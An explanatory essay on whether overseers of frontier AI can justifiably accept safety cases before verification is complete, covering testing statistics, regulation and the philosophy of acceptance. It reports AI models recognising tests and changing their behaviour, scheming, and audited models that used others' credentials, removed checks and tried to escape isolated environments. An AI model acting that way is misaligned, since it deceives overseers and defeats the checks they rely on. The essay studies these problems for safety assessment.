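# Whether overseers can justifiably accept AI safety cases before verification is complete

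## What is a safety case, and who decides whether to accept it?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft and cars. Since 2024, AI companies and government researchers have been drafting them for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models at least as capable as today's best. A safety case goes to an overseer, the body that decides whether the system may proceed. The overseer may be a regulator, a committee of the company's board, or an internal safety group.

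Overseers usually have to decide on a safety case before verification is complete. The company may not have run some of the tests, others may have results that nobody outside the company has checked, and a few results may fit a dangerous system as well as a safe one. If an overseer refused every incomplete case, it would block a great many releases, but it would serve no purpose if it accepted every case. Whether it can justifiably accept some incomplete cases depends on what a safety case contains, what it would take to verify one, and what power the overseer has to refuse.

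*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that the practice formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965 and later spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. It is based on a style of regulation that sets goals and leaves the operator of a plant free to choose the methods. The operator has to persuade the regulator that this plant, run in this way, is safe enough, and the regulator examines the operator's explanation.

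### The parts of a safety case

Suppose a company wants to release a coding assistant. It claims that the assistant, with its filters switched on, cannot break into a defended corporate network for a user with no hacking skill. As evidence, the company offers tests in which the assistant tried and failed to break into practice networks.

The test results support the claim only when joined to an argument that the practice networks were no harder to enter than real ones and that the testers gave the assistant good tools and plenty of attempts, so its failure in the tests makes success elsewhere unlikely. Each of those steps can be challenged. A reason to doubt the claim, or to doubt that the evidence supports it, is called a defeater. If the testers found signs that the assistant had recognised the tests and held back, that would be a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim. If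 a user got past the filters and into a real network, that would defeat the claim itself.

Safety cases sometimes leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues found this in a template from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models. The template went straight from evidence to the claim that a system posed no risk of novel cyberattack. The argument contains the assumptions, so without it an overseer doesn't know which one to test first.

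Safety engineers often draw the case as a tree to keep its parts visible. In the most common notation, Goal Structuring Notation, the main claim is at the top, with narrower claims below it, and the branches end in references to data or test results. Feakins and colleagues cite a 2014 finding that three-quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in this form. Their example for AI starts from the claim that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact, then splits into two dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training while pursuing other aims.

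*Safety Cases* (Joshua Clymer and colleagues, 2024) describes four recurring kinds of argument. An inability argument is that the system could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the system might be capable of causing one, but measures such as monitoring and limits on access would prevent it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause a catastrophe despite those measures but will behave as its developers intend. A deference argument is that AI advisers that have earned credibility judge the system to be safe.

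The coding assistant's case combines the first two kinds of argument, since the failed break-ins suggest inability and the filters are a form of control. Inability arguments are the easiest to test but also the first to fail as models improve. Once a model can break into the practice networks, its developer has to rely on control or trustworthiness instead, and an overseer must judge how the model would behave under conditions that no test has reproduced.

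### What a frontier safety case should do

People who agree on the definition of a safety case still disagree about what it should do. Feakins and colleagues, who work at the University of York, argue that the AI literature has adopted the name of the safety case, and much of its prestige, but left out a good part of the method. Their main complaint is that developers in older industries start a safety case with the first design decisions and continue it until the system is retired, while in much of the AI literature they write one only near the end, once the model exists. They then use it to argue that they looked for dangerous behaviour and did not find enough to worry about.

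They contrast this with aircraft engines. An aircraft is safe because engineers made a long series of decisions that reduced the chance of failure, and the safety case records those decisions. Manufacturers also test engines, for example by simulating bird strikes, but nobody considers an aircraft safe simply because the test aircraft did not crash. A comparable safety case for a frontier model would record which dangerous material the developer removed from the training data, what changed when early versions behaved badly, and whether managers considered the risks of a new architecture before building it.

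This is partly a difference of emphasis, as the York group acknowledges. Clymer and colleagues wrote mainly about deployment decisions but said their framework could be adapted to decisions about continuing training, and later authors briefly mention the stages before release. The emphasis still matters because an overseer who sees the case develop alongside the system can object while changing course is still cheap, whereas one who first sees it at the end can only approve or refuse release after the money has been spent.

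One reply to the York argument is that the comparison with engines makes AI seem better understood than it is. An aerospace engineer can usually say how a choice of alloy affects the strength of a blade. AI developers cannot trace a model's behaviour back to its training data nearly as precisely, so a careful development record is better evidence of the developer's care than of how the model will behave. Feakins and colleagues answer part of this objection. They reject other researchers' suggestion that arguments from organisational and training culture suit only systems of low capability, and hold that the more capable and opaque a system is, the more it matters what sort of organisation runs it. That seems right, but it does not show how design choices affect behaviour. Their worked example does not settle the matter either, because its evidence comes from published research on many systems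 rather than from the development record of a single model.

One part of their critique holds regardless of who is right about the rest. Advocates of safety cases for AI often cite the record of safety cases in dangerous industries. If AI developers do not use the techniques that produced that record, it does not support their safety cases, and an overseer cannot assume those cases are reliable just because safety cases worked for nuclear reactors.

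The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt is more sceptical. He has criticised safety cases for their effect on how people think, and would rather see developers concentrate on gathering evidence. The York researchers recognise the danger of what safety engineers call "paper safety", where a case exists to confirm a decision somebody has already made. They propose using the case to collect evidence as it accumulates, including evidence against the case's own claims. This probably helps, but how much depends on who reads the case. If the only reader wants to release the product, the case will tend towards paper safety however well its argument is structured.

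The reader also matters because no safety case removes all risk. Safety engineers first try to eliminate a hazard, then reduce its likelihood or severity, and then someone must decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it. In the older industries, that person is the "risk owner". Under British practice, the owner must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further reduction would cost grossly more than it gained. OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, reported a training method that cut the rate of scheming, or covert pursuit of unintended goals, from over 10% to under 1%. Feakins and colleagues use this as an AI example and suggest that the remaining scheming may count as residual risk accepted by the developer. They do not say that under 1% is low enough, and that can't be judged from the rates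 alone, because it also depends on how much harm a single instance could do.

### Three meanings of verification

Verifying a safety case means having someone who is able to find errors check that its claims and evidence hold. In practice, "verification" covers three activities that end in different ways.

Checking the evidence is the most concrete part of verification. For the coding assistant, an outside team would rerun the tests, read the logs, look for attempts the company left out, and confirm that the tested model is the one the company means to release. Given enough access and time, a team can finish this work for a fixed body of evidence. But a new version of the assistant or a change to its filters can make the old results irrelevant, and the team may then need to check again.

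Reviewers can finish checking whether each written step of the reasoning follows from the one before. They can also look for what the authors left out, but that search has no definite end, because someone may always think of another way the assistant could have misled its testers. Reviewers can have good grounds for stopping, such as a long run of new objections that failed, but stopping is still a judgment, and some doubt remains.

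Formal proof, the mathematician's form of verification, shows that a program meets a precise specification, given certain assumptions. Unlike testing, a proof can be complete, and a computer can check each line of it. But Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to be hard to apply to deep neural networks with general-purpose capabilities, and they note long-standing doubts about whether the methods are practical even for more modest software. Engineers might prove something about a small component, such as the code that decides which files the assistant can open, but no one has a precise specification of "does not help with serious crime" to prove anything against.

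So an overseer can reasonably ask for independent review of the listed evidence and the written steps before it decides, but not for a guarantee that no defeater remains, because nobody can ever give one.

### Who decides today

In the United Kingdom, the European Union and the United States, a company can release a frontier model without any public body approving a safety case. Governments have some power to demand information, and in some places to intervene, but the developer decides whether to release the model. China comes closer to requiring prior approval, because providers of public generative AI services must file a security assessment with the authorities. That process deals mostly with the content of a service's outputs and is not a review of a safety case in the engineering sense.

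AI companies assign this decision differently. Under OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee supervises. Anthropic's policy of the same period gave the decision to the chief executive and a designated safety officer. In both cases, the people who accept the remaining risk are also responsible for the company's commercial success.

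Even so, internal overseers sometimes say no. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* reports that Tom Duff Gordon, a policy executive at OpenAI, told MPs the company had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't refuse enough". WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press story, reports that Anthropic said on 30 November 2026 that it was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen safety. The public hears little about the cases that pass, so these decisions cannot show how often internal overseers accept a case that an outsider would not have accepted.

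TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reported that, at the same parliamentary hearing, OpenAI and Anthropic told MPs they would act if AISI or the intelligence agencies brought them evidence of danger. Duff Gordon said OpenAI could halt a model's deployment or training, and Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said his company would withdraw a model if the evidence was convincing. Both added that a company cannot always switch off a model that runs on somebody else's infrastructure. The company also still decides whether the evidence is convincing. This is also true of newer promises, such as independent assessors inside the laboratories and OpenAI's reviews in stages.

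#### The United Kingdom

AISI has the expertise to examine a safety case but no authority to reject one. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, describes the institute as a world leader but states that it "is not a regulator". Its work relies on voluntary cooperation, which, according to the committee, does not guarantee access to new models before release, disclosure of incidents, or any action when the institute's assessment differs from the company's. Another parliamentary committee had reached a similar view in September. According to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*, it found that British regulators have no powers to test AI systems before release or to prevent the release of one that poses unacceptable risks.

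A disputed case from the same month gives some idea of how far overseers can rely on voluntary access. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not given AISI its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to test before launching it to approved partners on 1 September. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which relays the story, similar organisations in the United States got access, and this was the first time Anthropic had excluded the institute from its pre-release testing.

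The report is plausible, but no one has confirmed it on the record. Anthropic had not answered ITPro when the article appeared. The Cabinet Office replied that AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the week before, but it neither confirmed nor denied anything about Mythos 5.1. When an opposition leader raised the report in the Commons, the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, spoke about AI's risks to national security in general, judging by LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'*. The silence is not strong evidence either way, because ministers had already said in January that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models are being tested, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). If the report is true, Anthropic broke no British rule, because none required it to submit the model.

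Access would not have settled the outcome anyway. In a debate recorded in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a member of the House of Lords claimed that AISI had found ways around the safeguards of two earlier Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos, before their launch, and that Anthropic released them regardless. This is one politician's account, and finding a weakness does not show that release was wrong, since the company may have repaired it or had other protections in place. But British law did not require Anthropic to explain which was the case.

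#### The European Union

The European Commission, acting through its AI Office, has the strongest formal powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and require the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

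Developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce serious risks, and those that have signed the code of practice under the Act send the Office a safety report around the time of release. This report resembles a safety case, and the Office may well read it critically, but developers do not need its consent to release a model. The Office can intervene, usually after release, but this helps less with a model whose weights anyone can download, because nobody can recall the copies.

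#### The United States

The federal government relies mainly on voluntary agreements with AI companies. In 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute arranged access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined, and the institute's successor had completed more than 40 assessments. The White House later introduced a separate review process, which is also voluntary and whose details only the participating companies know, according to AI Now Institute's *the new secret white house ai rulebook*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a model has to meet any standard, or what that standard is.

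The US government has nevertheless shown that it can restrict access to a model. In June 2026 it imposed temporary export controls that barred foreign users from Anthropic's latest models. Access to OpenAI's latest models subsequently narrowed to organisations that the administration had approved, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. These restrictions did not require a developer to present a safety case, and controlling exports means deciding who may use a system, which is different from deciding whether it is safe.

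Some states have gone further than the federal government on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report the extent to which outside evaluators helped assess a model. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on published safety plans and incident reports. A stricter California bill, SB 1047, would have required a yearly independent audit, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. Even under that bill, the auditor would have reported on whether the developer had complied with the law but would have had no say in whether a model was released.

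#### What the Commons committee wants to change

In the hearings behind *Guardrails for growth*, developers assured MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but each company applies its own safety threshold and judges for itself whether it has met it, according to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. Two companies could therefore give the same assurance in good faith and mean different things by it.

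The committee proposes separating jobs that the developer now combines. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, AISI would supply technical evidence, and a new regulator, distinct from AISI, would enforce those decisions. The regulator could make developers submit their safety claims to outside review, halt high-risk training runs and tests, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control. Material changes to a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment. The committee also wants the safeguards to apply during development, so it agrees with the York group about timing.

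A regulator with these powers could finally reject a safety case. It would also have to decide what to do with one that had not been fully checked, a decision British law currently leaves to the developer. The committee has asked for a bill in the next parliamentary session. When Burnham spoke to senior MPs about AI on 30 November, his government was still only offering companies AISI's expertise for independent evaluation of their models, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

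## Why can the evidence stay undecided when the decision is due?

Some of the doubt about an unfinished safety case comes from work nobody has done yet. If the coding assistant's reviewers have read only half of the test logs, two more weeks will let them read the rest. But they might read every log and still not know whether the assistant failed to break into the practice networks because it couldn't, or because it noticed that the networks were fake. Another year of the same tests would not resolve that question. An overseer who delays a decision needs a reason to think the delay will remove the doubt, and there is little reason to think it will for several of the most important doubts about AI systems.

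### What a clean test record can support

Even ideal tests support only a limited claim. If the assistant has the same probability p of getting into the network in every trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it never gets in during n trials is (1 − p)^n. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n trials in which the assistant never gets in, testers can say with 95% confidence that p is below about 3/n.

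On that rule, 3,000 clean trials support a claim of about 1 in 1,000. If users then made a million such requests, 1,000 successful break-ins would still be consistent with the tests. To support a claim of 1 in a million, the company would need about 3 million clean trials. If each trial took an hour and the company ran 1,000 copies of the assistant at once, that would take about four months. A single failure would raise the bound by more than half. If the engineers then repaired the fault, the earlier trials would have been run on a different system from the repaired one.

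This doubt shrinks with time, but too slowly for the worst harms. The classic account of the problem is *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), which starts from a civil aviation requirement of less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft operating over 30 years has roughly a one in ten chance of at least one such failure.

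They then asked what an observer with no prior opinion about the failure rate could conclude after t₀ hours without a failure. The probability that the system runs for another t hours without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t), which is one half when t equals t₀. A thousand failure-free hours therefore give even odds of another thousand. To get even odds of a billion more, the testers would have to watch the system run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years on one machine.

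An observer who already had good reason to trust the system could conclude more, but that conclusion would rest mostly on the prior trust. In one of their examples, someone who wants even odds that a system will run for a million hours without failing, but will test it for only a thousand, must practically believe in those odds before testing begins.

Littlewood and Strigini looked for sources of such a belief and found most of them weak. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, an observer who began with no opinion should give the next attempt a probability of (n + 1)/(n + 2) of succeeding. After ten safe products, the observer should therefore still give the eleventh a 1 in 12 chance of being unsafe. Debugging also has diminishing returns, because engineers tend to find the most frequent faults first. In the tests of one command and control system, total running time grew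 almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

Later writers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed numerical limit on what anyone can show about software. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, denied this, since the limit depends on the system and on what evidence people can collect about it. It accepted that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests affordable. But this shifted the doubt to the test equipment and to the "oracle", the part that decides whether each output was correct. In AI testing, the oracle is often another model. After a few million trials, an overseer may learn more from checking the oracle than from running another million.

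### Why AI trials count for less

The 3/n rule assumes that the trials are independent of one another and representative of real use. AI tests often fail on both counts.

Trials aren't independent when testers write many versions of a few scenarios. Anthropic's October 2025 report on Claude Haiku 4.5, which the software developer Simon Willison (2025) quotes, described a suite of many similar variants of three core scenarios. If a model recognises one variant as a test, it will probably recognise the similar ones too. Statisticians roughly correct for such clusters by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each cluster and ρ is the correlation between trials within it. With 3,000 trials in three clusters and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number of trials is about 30, and the bound on the failure rate rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10. Testers can't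 estimate the correlation from a run with no failures, because every trial came out the same.

A representative test draws its cases in the proportions that real use will produce. This is hard for a product that nobody has released, and harder when some users are looking for weaknesses. Someone who wants the coding assistant's help with a break-in will keep rewording requests until one works. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that Anthropic argued in a paper of 13 November 2026 that single prompts and refusal rates may not show how a model behaves in real situations. The company called for tests that follow a conversation as it develops. A model may refuse at first and then help after the user gradually changes the context.

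Better sampling would help, but Navaie (2026) argues in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* that no finite set of tests can give comprehensive assurance, because the inputs and outputs of a capable general-purpose system are effectively unlimited. Engineers in other fields partly avoid this problem because their systems usually behave smoothly. For example, a beam that holds ten tonnes will also hold nine. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software lacks this property, since an unusual combination of events can trigger a failure that heavier but more ordinary use would never reveal. Language models seem unlikely to behave more smoothly, since their answers may change with the wording of a question.

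But some gaps come from neglect. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) found that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. No such list can be complete, but an overseer can fairly send back a case whose authors never tried to make one.

It may also be unclear what counts as a correct result. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) note in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI systems have no stable standard of correctness, so developers argue that a system is no worse than the person or program it replaces. Often nobody has certified that baseline either. More trials can then show more precisely how the two compare without showing that either is safe.

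### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may behave differently during it, in which case the results show only how it behaves when tested. Researchers call the ability to recognise tests evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured it by asking 12 models to distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In each family of closed models, the newest did best. The strongest model in the study, Claude Opus 4.6, already has several successors, so current models would probably score higher.

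Li and colleagues measured whether models can tell the difference when asked, but not whether models raise the question unprompted or act on the answer. Anthropic has tried to measure something closer to that. According to cheema (2026), in the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the company examined Claude Mythos 5.2 with tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge model then scored each transcript from its behavioural audit. In 43% of the transcripts, Mythos 5.2 appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let that shape a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

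cheema complains that the system card, the report a developer publishes about a new model, gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behaviour. The complaint is fair, because 43% could mean that the audit is nearly worthless or that it is slightly biased, depending on which choices changed and in which direction.

Reading what a model writes is not enough to catch its awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, a web summary of Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, breaks down the audit by turn of conversation. The model mentioned a test in only 1.1% of turns. In another 6.5%, its internal activity suggested awareness that its text did not mention. Someone who read only the text would have missed about six in seven of the turns with clear signs of awareness. A further 9.4% of turns were ambiguous.

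The most direct comparison between tests and real use comes from OpenAI. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study of 3 November in which two of the company's researchers tested whether six models respect warnings, then looked for comparable situations in anonymised logs from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones. Unexpectedly, the models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points.

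According to the researchers, success depended on what the model guessed the test was for. When it correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded in 61.3% of attempts. When it thought it was supposed to resist malicious instructions hidden in its inputs, success fell to 22.8%. The researchers matched test cases with real ones only approximately and studied only six models. Still, if the result holds up, an overseer can't correct for test recognition simply by marking good scores down, because recognizing a test can lower a score as well as raise it.

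Some evidence suggests that recognising a test matters less than the headline rates imply. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Knecht and colleagues that when reasoning models say they are in a test, this has little effect on what they do. It also cites work in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition were separate abilities. Yet it mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give any alignment assessment of a model because it seemed to recognise the evaluation. These findings are compatible because a small average effect is reassuring about ordinary behaviour, whereas a safety case against catastrophe depends on rare behaviour. A model that hid something in one conversation in 10,000 would barely change the average.

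In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI could not rule out that some of the fall in scheming they reported came from models recognising the tests. That October, Anthropic withheld the full Haiku 4.5 results from its three-scenario suite for the same reason, according to the passage Willison quotes. By June 2026, Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level within months, according to *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026).

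More time helps only partly. Testers can build more realistic environments, but according to Infobae, OpenAI acknowledges that an environment that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. A model can recognize even a replay of real conversations as a test if the simulated tools return inconsistent answers. Researchers have also altered a model's internal activity so that it behaved in a test as it did with real users. This is promising, but they knew what to look for because they had trained the model to behave differently in tests, and the method requires access to the model's internals. An overseer who waits for a better test of one model may get it only when the developer submits the next model.

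### Systems that change during the review

Safety assessors conventionally assume that a system won't change while they assess it. Lee and colleagues point out that a business that builds on another company's model can't guarantee this, because the supplier may update the model without notice. The developer of a frontier model can at least freeze a version for the reviewers. But what that version can do also depends on the prompts people give it and the tools they connect to it, as Ziosi and colleagues note, and on techniques that users have yet to invent. If the coding assistant gains a web browser halfway through the review, its failed break-ins without one provide little evidence about what it could do with one.

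Repairs cause a similar difficulty. If reviewers find a phrasing that gets past the assistant's filters and the company retrains the model to refuse it, the retraining may create a new weakness elsewhere. Littlewood and Strigini said of ordinary software that the only way to gain high confidence in a repair seemed to be to run the repaired program for a long time without seeing a failure. If a thorough review keeps finding problems, the company may therefore never have a version with a long clean record.

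New evidence can also arrive from outside the review. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from very low to low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures of incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, so the higher rating does not necessarily mean that its models had become more dangerous. An overseer that had relied on the earlier rating would have needed some way to reopen its decision.

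### Checks that nobody has made

Other missing evidence is easier to get, but often nobody independent has looked for it. Navaie ran a pilot study of ten alignment papers: four on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpreting models' internal workings and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim. Nine openly discussed their limitations, though the pilot's standard for this was low.

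Navaie acknowledges that the pilot is small. One person coded all ten papers, so we don't know whether a second reader would have agreed. The 95% confidence interval for the share of papers citing independent verification runs from 0 to 27.8%, close to the 30% upper bound that the 3/n rule gives for ten papers. A full study of at least 30 papers, with a second coder, is in progress. Navaie nonetheless concludes that independent verification cannot be common in the field. That may well be right, but a missing citation is weak evidence for it, because a paper usually appears before anyone outside has had a chance to repeat the work. Tracking each claim for a few years after publication would be a better measure.

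Even so, safety cases use methods from papers like these, and an overseer should not assume that anyone outside the original team has checked them. Money and access would resolve most of this doubt. A second team could repeat many of these experiments within weeks or months, and a developer that wants an early decision could pay for the work before it submits the case.

### What formal proof could settle

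A proof can avoid several of these problems. Suppose engineers prove that the coding assistant's permission system never lets it write outside one folder. The proof covers every possible request, including those no tester thought of, so the 3/n bound does not apply. The proof also holds whether or not the assistant recognises a test, because the result does not depend on how the assistant chooses to behave.

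The proof does not show whether the permission system is the right thing to worry about. According to Infobae, automated audits at OpenAI found models that had used other people's credentials to complete tasks, removed checks that stood in their way and tried to leave an isolated environment to recover lost data. A permission system can work exactly as specified and still give access to a model that presents someone else's valid password, in which case the system would be unsafe even though the proof was correct.

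Littlewood and Strigini made the general point that a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the world. Engineers in other fields allow for such mismatches with a safety margin, like a thicker beam, but software has no obvious equivalent. A proof may also contain a mistake, and finding one doesn't show how often the system fails. In 1993 they thought proofs might eventually give "practically complete" assurance for small, well-understood problems, but could not yet name such a problem. By 2011 the tools had improved, but nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false.

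A proof is most useful to an overseer when it removes a component from the safety argument. If the case no longer depends on how the model behaves inside the folder, reviewers can spend their time on the ways out of the folder.

### Four levels of access to the evidence

How much an overseer can learn before the decision depends heavily on whether the system exists yet and how far anyone can test it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) calls this "epistemic access" and divides it into four regimes. The paper places two AI cases in separate regimes. One is a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots working alongside people, and the other is the superintelligence in Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The label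 reader and the released assistant in the table fit the paper's descriptions of the other two.

| State of the system | AI example | Source of the evidence | What a reviewer can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| It exists, has known limits, and testers can test it directly | A fixed model that reads parcel labels in one warehouse | Measurements of the system itself | The answer, within a stated tolerance |
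| It exists, but nobody can test it exhaustively | A coding assistant already in public use | Tests within a limited range, and experience with similar systems | Part of the answer, with some doubt left over |
| It does not exist yet, but resembles known systems | The robotics company's coding agent | Predecessors, components and established theory | Whether the argument is reasonable in the light of precedent |
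| Nothing like it has ever existed | Superintelligence | Analogy, comparable transitions in history, and contested theory | Only the quality of the reasoning |

More testing can settle most doubts about the label reader. For the released assistant, it settles doubts within the range of the tests, but applying the results beyond that range still relies on theory. In the robotics case, coding agents already exist, but the company has presumably yet to build the whole arrangement of agent, controls and robots, so nobody can test it. Barrett and colleagues observe that licensing authorities routinely make high-stakes decisions about plants that exist only as designs, and they credit the company's extra controls with keeping its case in this regime. For superintelligence, waiting produces more analogies and perhaps better theory, but no measurements.

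The classification is untested in practice. Barrett and colleagues tried their wider method on only these two cases, one invented and the other a book's argument. An overseer may find that a real system falls between regimes. For example, a frontier model already exists in the last weeks before its release, but it has no users yet, and much of the argument is about its users.

The most useful part of the scheme is Barrett and colleagues' argument that developers can redesign a system, or release it gradually, so that a decision that would have relied on precedent can draw on direct evidence. A company might give the coding assistant to 200 customers with full logging before it gives it to everyone. But an overseer must then accept the system, at least for those customers, before some of the evidence exists. An overseer that refuses any release until it has this evidence will never get it,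 however long it waits. Whether the evidence justifies the early release depends on the harm those first customers could suffer or cause.

Gradual release also assumes that dangers will appear while they are still small. That assumption is reasonable for a coding assistant that deletes the wrong files. Yudkowsky and Soares reject it for superintelligence because they expect a misaligned system to hide its aims until nobody can stop it. If they are right, an overseer can learn almost nothing about a large release from a small one that goes well.

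## Is an oversight body's acceptance the same as believing the system is safe?

Suppose an overseer lets 200 customers try the coding assistant, although its members aren't sure the assistant is safe. The approval could still be reasonable, because approving a system is a decision about what to do, and people can make such decisions while in doubt. But customers will probably take the approval to mean that the members are convinced the assistant is safe, so the members need to know what they have committed themselves to and what explanation they owe the public.

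### Choosing what to rely on

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen distinguished belief from acceptance in a 1989 article and in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). Gilbert and Pilchman quote his definitions in *Belief, Acceptance, and What Happens in Groups*. A person believes a claim if they are disposed to feel that it is true when they think about it. They accept it if they have a policy of using it as a premise, in a particular context, when deciding what to do or think, whether or not they feel that it is true.

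A reviewer who has read the assistant's test logs might be 80% confident that it can't break into a defended network. She didn't choose that figure, and she can't raise it to 95% just because the company wants an answer by Friday. Her confidence is belief in Cohen's sense, which is involuntary and comes in degrees. But she can choose whether to reason from the claim when she votes, and that choice has no degrees.

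Alston, in *Belief, Acceptance, and Religious Faith*, gives the example of a defensive captain in American football, who must position his players before he knows the other team's next play. He thinks a run through the middle is most likely. He isn't sure, but he accepts that it will happen and lines up his team accordingly. He couldn't accept just any claim, such as that the quarterback will run the wrong way down the field. Adopting a claim as a working hypothesis is weaker than accepting it. For example, an engineer who assumes during a drill that the assistant's filters have failed hasn't accepted that they have.

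Other philosophers have criticised Cohen for identifying belief with a feeling. For example, a widow may feel that her husband is in the house while knowing he is dead. Alston treats the feeling as one of several signs of belief, along with a tendency to act on the claim and to reason from it. On his account, somebody who already feels sure of a claim gains nothing by also accepting it. That may be true of one person deciding alone, but an institution still needs acceptance as a separate step, because a reviewer's certainty doesn't authorise a release until the overseer decides to act on it.

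Acceptance can also demand more than belief. Suppose the reviewer hears from a friend at the company that the assistant did superbly in some unpublished tests. She can't help becoming more confident, but she can keep the story out of the panel's reasoning because nobody has checked it. Jurors are in a similar position when a judge tells them to disregard a confession. They may still believe it but can reach a verdict without relying on it. Cohen discusses juries in *Should a Jury Say What It Believes or What It Accepts?* (1991).

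How much harm a mistake would do also probably affects acceptance more than belief. In *The pragmatic hypothesis testing theory of self-deception and the belief/acceptance distinction*, Lynch discusses a psychological theory on which people require more evidence for a belief when being wrong would harm them more, but thinks the theory more likely describes what people accept. If so, an overseer can demand stronger evidence about a more dangerous system without pretending to be less confident that the system is safe. An overseer has to ask what it may accept, which is a different question from the one William Clifford and William James disagreed about, whether a person may believe something on insufficient evidence.

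Acceptance has a drawback for safety decisions because it leaves out the degree of doubt. Cohen held that people who accept a set of claims also accept whatever they take to follow from them, but that belief doesn't work this way. If a safety case depends on ten independent premises and the reviewer is 95% confident of each, she should be only about 60% confident that all ten are true (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60). Yet if she accepts each premise, she also accepts the conclusion. She therefore needs to assess her confidence in the conclusion separately, and an overseer needs to record it.

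### Accepting a premise for one use

In *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, Bratman (1992) argues that practical pressures can make it reasonable to accept a claim in one context but not in another where it is also relevant. He distinguishes accepting a claim from supposing it or pretending it is true.

Safety cases already allow for context to some extent, because each one covers only a stated use. "The assistant is safe for 200 monitored customers" may be true while "the assistant is safe for the public" is false. Bratman's point adds to this when two decisions share a premise. Both claims might depend on the premise that the assistant did not recognise the practice networks as tests. That premise is about the past, so it can't be true for the pilot and false for the public release.

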